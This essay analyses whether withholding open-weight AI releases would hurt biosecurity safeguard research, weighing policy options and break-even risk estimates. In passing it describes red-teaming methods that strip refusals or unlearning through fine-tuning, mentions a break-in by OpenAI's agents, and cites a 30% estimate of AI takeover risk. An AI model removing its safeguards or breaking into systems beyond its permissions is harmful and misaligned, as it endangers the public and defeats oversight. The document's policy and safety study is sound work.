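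The White House's AI review program exempts American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The Chinese state news agency cites American press reports, whose unnamed sources said the program covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Exempt models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

NTIA had recommended that the government decide which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and publish the results where possible. The August framework instead covers closed models, which a company can still change or withdraw, and excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Testing closed models could provide the early warning NTIA wanted, but a test of cyber abilities gives little warning about biological risks, and the White House didn't intend to publish the framework.

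The exemption also doesn't mean that officials had concluded that the research benefits outweigh the risks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous" role and that regulation would strangle growth and innovation, but his reported case for light regulation didn't rest on safety research. The exemption leaves much of the independent testing of open models to researchers outside government.

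### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Representative Gabe Evans sponsored the bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

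These provisions divide models by country of origin, which does little for biosecurity. Fine-tuning removes refusals from American and Chinese models alike, and a model that contains dangerous virology knowledge is no safer to release if its developer is American.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

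China may also restrict its own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. The Chinese government has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS thinks could mark a turn away from China's long support for open weights. Researchers outside China could therefore lose access to new Chinese models even if the US government never restricts them.

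## What would safeguard research lose if weights were withheld?

In July 2026, while US officials were considering bans on Chinese open-weight models, AI companies publicly debated whether open weights help anyone build safeguards. The open letter that Microsoft published on July 24 argued that they do, because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open ones let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine them, find weaknesses and develop protections. The signatories compared this to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace.

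Dario Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he didn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid vaccines. Gopal and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023, calling biotechnology "offense-dominant".

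Amodei's example supports his point about attackers and defenders, but it doesn't show that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. The speed of vaccine production has no bearing on whether researchers can use public models to study unlearning. He also wrote, correctly, that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, but researchers can still use these models to study guardrails for closed ones.

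The letter never mentions biology, and its argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks. The best example of that argument is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyze the attack, so it used open-weight models instead. But defenders can fix a flaw in a computer system soon after finding it, much faster than anyone can protect a population from a new virus.

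Both sides have money at stake. The website The State of AI points out that Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. Anthropic sells closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to offer shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But these interests don't fully explain who signed. Google and OpenAI also offer mostly closed models, and both joined within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). One of them, EleutherAI, helped run *Deep Ignorance*, so it has experience building safeguards for open models.

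### The argument from research

The letter's claim about safeguards is only one part of a case for releasing capable models. A full argument from biosecurity research would need four premises:

1. Safeguard research uses open-weight models.
2. It needs new and highly capable ones, not just those already public.
3. No other form of access would do.
4. What researchers learn reduces biological risk by more than the release increases it.

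*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, concludes that access to open models supports advances beyond what closed models allow. Nearly 90% of the papers in its sample had authors at academic institutions and about half had authors at companies, so academics would probably be most affected by a loss of access.

The evidence that safeguard researchers need new models is weaker, since most of the experiments on unlearning and tampering used small models that were already public. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* counted model names in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers. In the third quarter of 2026, up to late August, 1.92% of papers mentioned Meta's Llama and 1.30% mentioned Qwen. This suggests that researchers keep working with a familiar model family for years, although the count covers all AI research and a mention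 doesn't prove that anyone ran the model.

Views also differ on how much research the largest releases have made possible. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek R1 with opening up independent safety research near the frontier. But one critic who looked for safety research using the full weights of R1 and the related V3 found very little, because people mostly used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. That could change as the tools for running large models improve.

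Model size matters for some questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Without safeguards, larger models had greater dangerous abilities, so the gap between the guarded and unguarded versions widened with size. A researcher who tested only small models would have underestimated the danger. But all of these models, including the largest, are already public, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers need another release.

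Whether other kinds of access could replace open weights depends on what developers are willing to offer, and so far few outsiders have had deep access to a closed model. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that some of the closed models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices ran without their biosecurity safeguards. This is encouraging because it shows that researchers can measure how much an unguarded model helps people without anyone releasing its weights. But they still have no comparable arrangement for attacking a closed model that has undergone unlearning as freely as Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU.

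The last premise has the least support. Open research has exposed weak safeguards, which has probably prevented some misplaced confidence. But the safeguards that work best, such as classifiers and account monitoring, protect closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of technical protections for open-weight models as a key evidence gap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says it's unclear whether anyone will ever achieve tamper-resistant safeguards. Her RAND team's strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale attack therefore also relies on screening DNA orders, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough to deter attackers. Better research on model safeguards could improve only part of that strategy.

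### Three ways to withhold

**Withholding all new weights** would leave researchers with every model released so far. At first they would lose little, but their models would gradually become less like the systems people use. A strict ban would do more immediate harm because it would also cover models that researchers make themselves. The altered Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues attacked, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and Che and colleagues' 64 altered models were all new weights when they appeared. A ban that stopped researchers from sharing such models would damage the part of open research that has worked best.

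Exempting small or weak models would avoid most of this damage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists research, especially by safety organizations and universities, among the benefits of open weights. It also notes that the benefits depend on how much else the developer shares.

**Withholding only models that cross a biological risk threshold** is closer to what critics of open release propose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights can advance safety research, but calls it irresponsible to release a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It gives expert-level virology as an example of such a threshold. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release based on demonstrated safety. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones pose extra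 risk.

In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a version of this policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

- **Below the strongest open-weight model:** DeepSeek may release the weights.
- **At or above that level but below the global frontier:** it must analyze and reduce the risks and approve the release. It must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.
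- **At or above the global frontier:** it may not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its safety limits.

This policy would leave researchers with many capable models, and it requires a developer known for open weights to justify its riskiest releases. But DeepSeek compares its models with other companies' models, which keep improving, while the knowledge needed to make a known virus stays the same. If the strongest open model were already dangerous, a slightly weaker one would fall in the lowest tier. That release might add little risk by itself, but Wallace and colleagues warned that many small steps can add up. Testing a model without guardrails is also a weaker test than retraining it for harm, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

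**Delaying release** would give researchers the same weights later. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. A delay does little harm to safeguard research, and it could help if outside researchers could test the model while the developer could still change it.

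A delay is less useful for biological defense. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders get a system before everyone else. The head start helps only if they finish their defenses before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If the average times are 1/μ for the defense and 1/λ for the attackers' substitute, and the release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

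μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. With a one-year delay, a software fix that takes a month on average has a 93% chance of arriving in time. A biological defense that takes three years has a 19% chance, which is optimistic because the formula allows the defense to be ready within weeks.

In Commey's model, people gain less from a release if they would soon have found a substitute anyway. With his starting values, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would find one within a year if the weights were withheld. Release therefore helps the defenders more, if both groups find the AI model equally useful. But amateurs with almost no other way to get a comparable model would gain nearly its full benefit, and they are a large part of the worry in biology. Each policy Commey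 compares comes out best under some assumptions, so choosing between them with his model would require better numbers.

The table compares what each policy would cost the main lines of research, assuming that all older weights remain available.

| Research | Withhold all new weights | Withhold above a biological threshold | Delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Older models still work for most studies but become less like current systems | Little, because many new models remain available | Little |
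| Red-teaming | Outsiders can't retrain new models for harm, though most attackers can't either | Outsiders need the developer's help to test the most dangerous models | Little, with a possible gain from testing before release |
| Unlearning | Researchers can't publish altered models for others to attack | Outsiders can't test methods on the models that know the most | Almost nothing |
| Tamper resistance | Researchers can't publish protected models, and size comparisons stop at today's largest | Size comparisons stop near the threshold | Comparisons with larger models come later |
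| Data filtering | Researchers can train filtered models but can't publish them | Almost nothing at the sizes researchers can afford | Almost nothing |

Red-teaming would lose the most under the threshold policy, because tests on harmless stand-ins can't measure how much help a dangerous model gives. The other large losses would come from a rule that also covered researchers' own models. If developers released fewer models, there would be less need for research on tamper resistance, so some studies could disappear without a loss to safety.

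### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, an AI safety researcher estimated that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world in which nobody releases such models and closed ones have strong safeguards. It is an average over many possible futures, and in most of them there would be no pandemic caused by such weapons in a given year.

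The estimate starts from Covid, which it assumes killed about 30 million people, and supposes that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At exactly 0.1 points, the expected toll is

30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid. The researcher expected most of the harm to come from a few extreme events and called the number very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many people would both want to attempt an attack and be competent enough to do so.

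The same researcher still thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the harms. Open weights let people outside the companies fine-tune models freely, study their internals and work without refusals, which speeds up safety research. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would be very valuable. But the researcher wasn't willing to campaign for release, because it would probably lead to deaths, and thought companies releasing such models should at least filter virology out of the training data.

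The expected benefit in this concession comes mainly from reducing the risk of AI takeover, not from preventing biological attacks, so it doesn't support the argument from biosecurity research. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely would weigh the same deaths against a much smaller benefit. The researcher also said that giving safety researchers better access to closed models would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights.

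### A break-even calculation

The comparison in the fourth premise can be written as a short formula. On biological grounds alone, a release pays for itself if

n × r × R > a

- **R** is the yearly risk of a major epidemic that capable AI adds when safeguards are weak.
- **r** is the share of that risk that future safeguard research could remove.
- **n** is the share of that improvement that depends on the new weights, rather than on older models or controlled access.
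- **a** is the yearly risk that the release adds.

Forecasts give a rough value for R. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The difference gives R = 0.95 percentage points.

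No survey gives r or n, so the starting values of r = 20% and n = 10% are only illustrations. The calculation sets a at 0.1 points, slightly below the increase assumed in the estimate of 100,000 deaths, and assumes that all these epidemics would be equally deadly.

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.019 percentage points

With these inputs, the release adds about five times as much risk as the research removes. If each epidemic killed 30 million people, the research would prevent an average of about 5,700 deaths a year and the release would cause 30,000. The next table changes one input at a time.

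| Inputs | Risk removed by research | Risk added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.019 points | 0.1 points |
| Research removes all the risk (r = 100%) | 0.095 points | 0.1 points |
| Half the improvement needs the new weights (n = 50%) | 0.095 points | 0.1 points |
| The release adds very little risk (a = 0.005 points) | 0.019 points | 0.005 points |

With n at its starting value, even perfect safeguards wouldn't quite make up for the risk added by the release. For the release to break even, more than half of all future improvement would have to depend on the new weights, which is hard to believe when so much of the research has used small or old models. A lower added risk would easily reverse this result. The release breaks even if it adds 0.019 percentage points of risk a year, or about one extra epidemic in 5,300 years.

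The added risk is also the input people know least about. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned that Hong's trial had found no significant benefit from the models, the median among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median rose to 0.7%.

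The effect of withholding weights is also hard to separate from the effects of other measures. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the 1.25% risk to fall to 0.4% if companies kept weights closed and prevented jailbreaks and if governments required suppliers to screen DNA orders, but they judged these measures as a package. If the package worked as well as they expected, only 0.1 percentage points of AI-related risk would remain. Research on the new weights would then remove 0.002 percentage points with the starting values of n and r.

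The inputs also affect each other. A release usually adds little risk when similar models are already public, but then researchers also gain little from it. If n falls from 10% to 2% in the last row of the table, the research removes about 0.004 points, roughly as much as the release adds. Biosecurity research then gives little reason to release or withhold such a model's weights, and the decision would depend on other benefits, such as lower prices, privacy and cyber defense.
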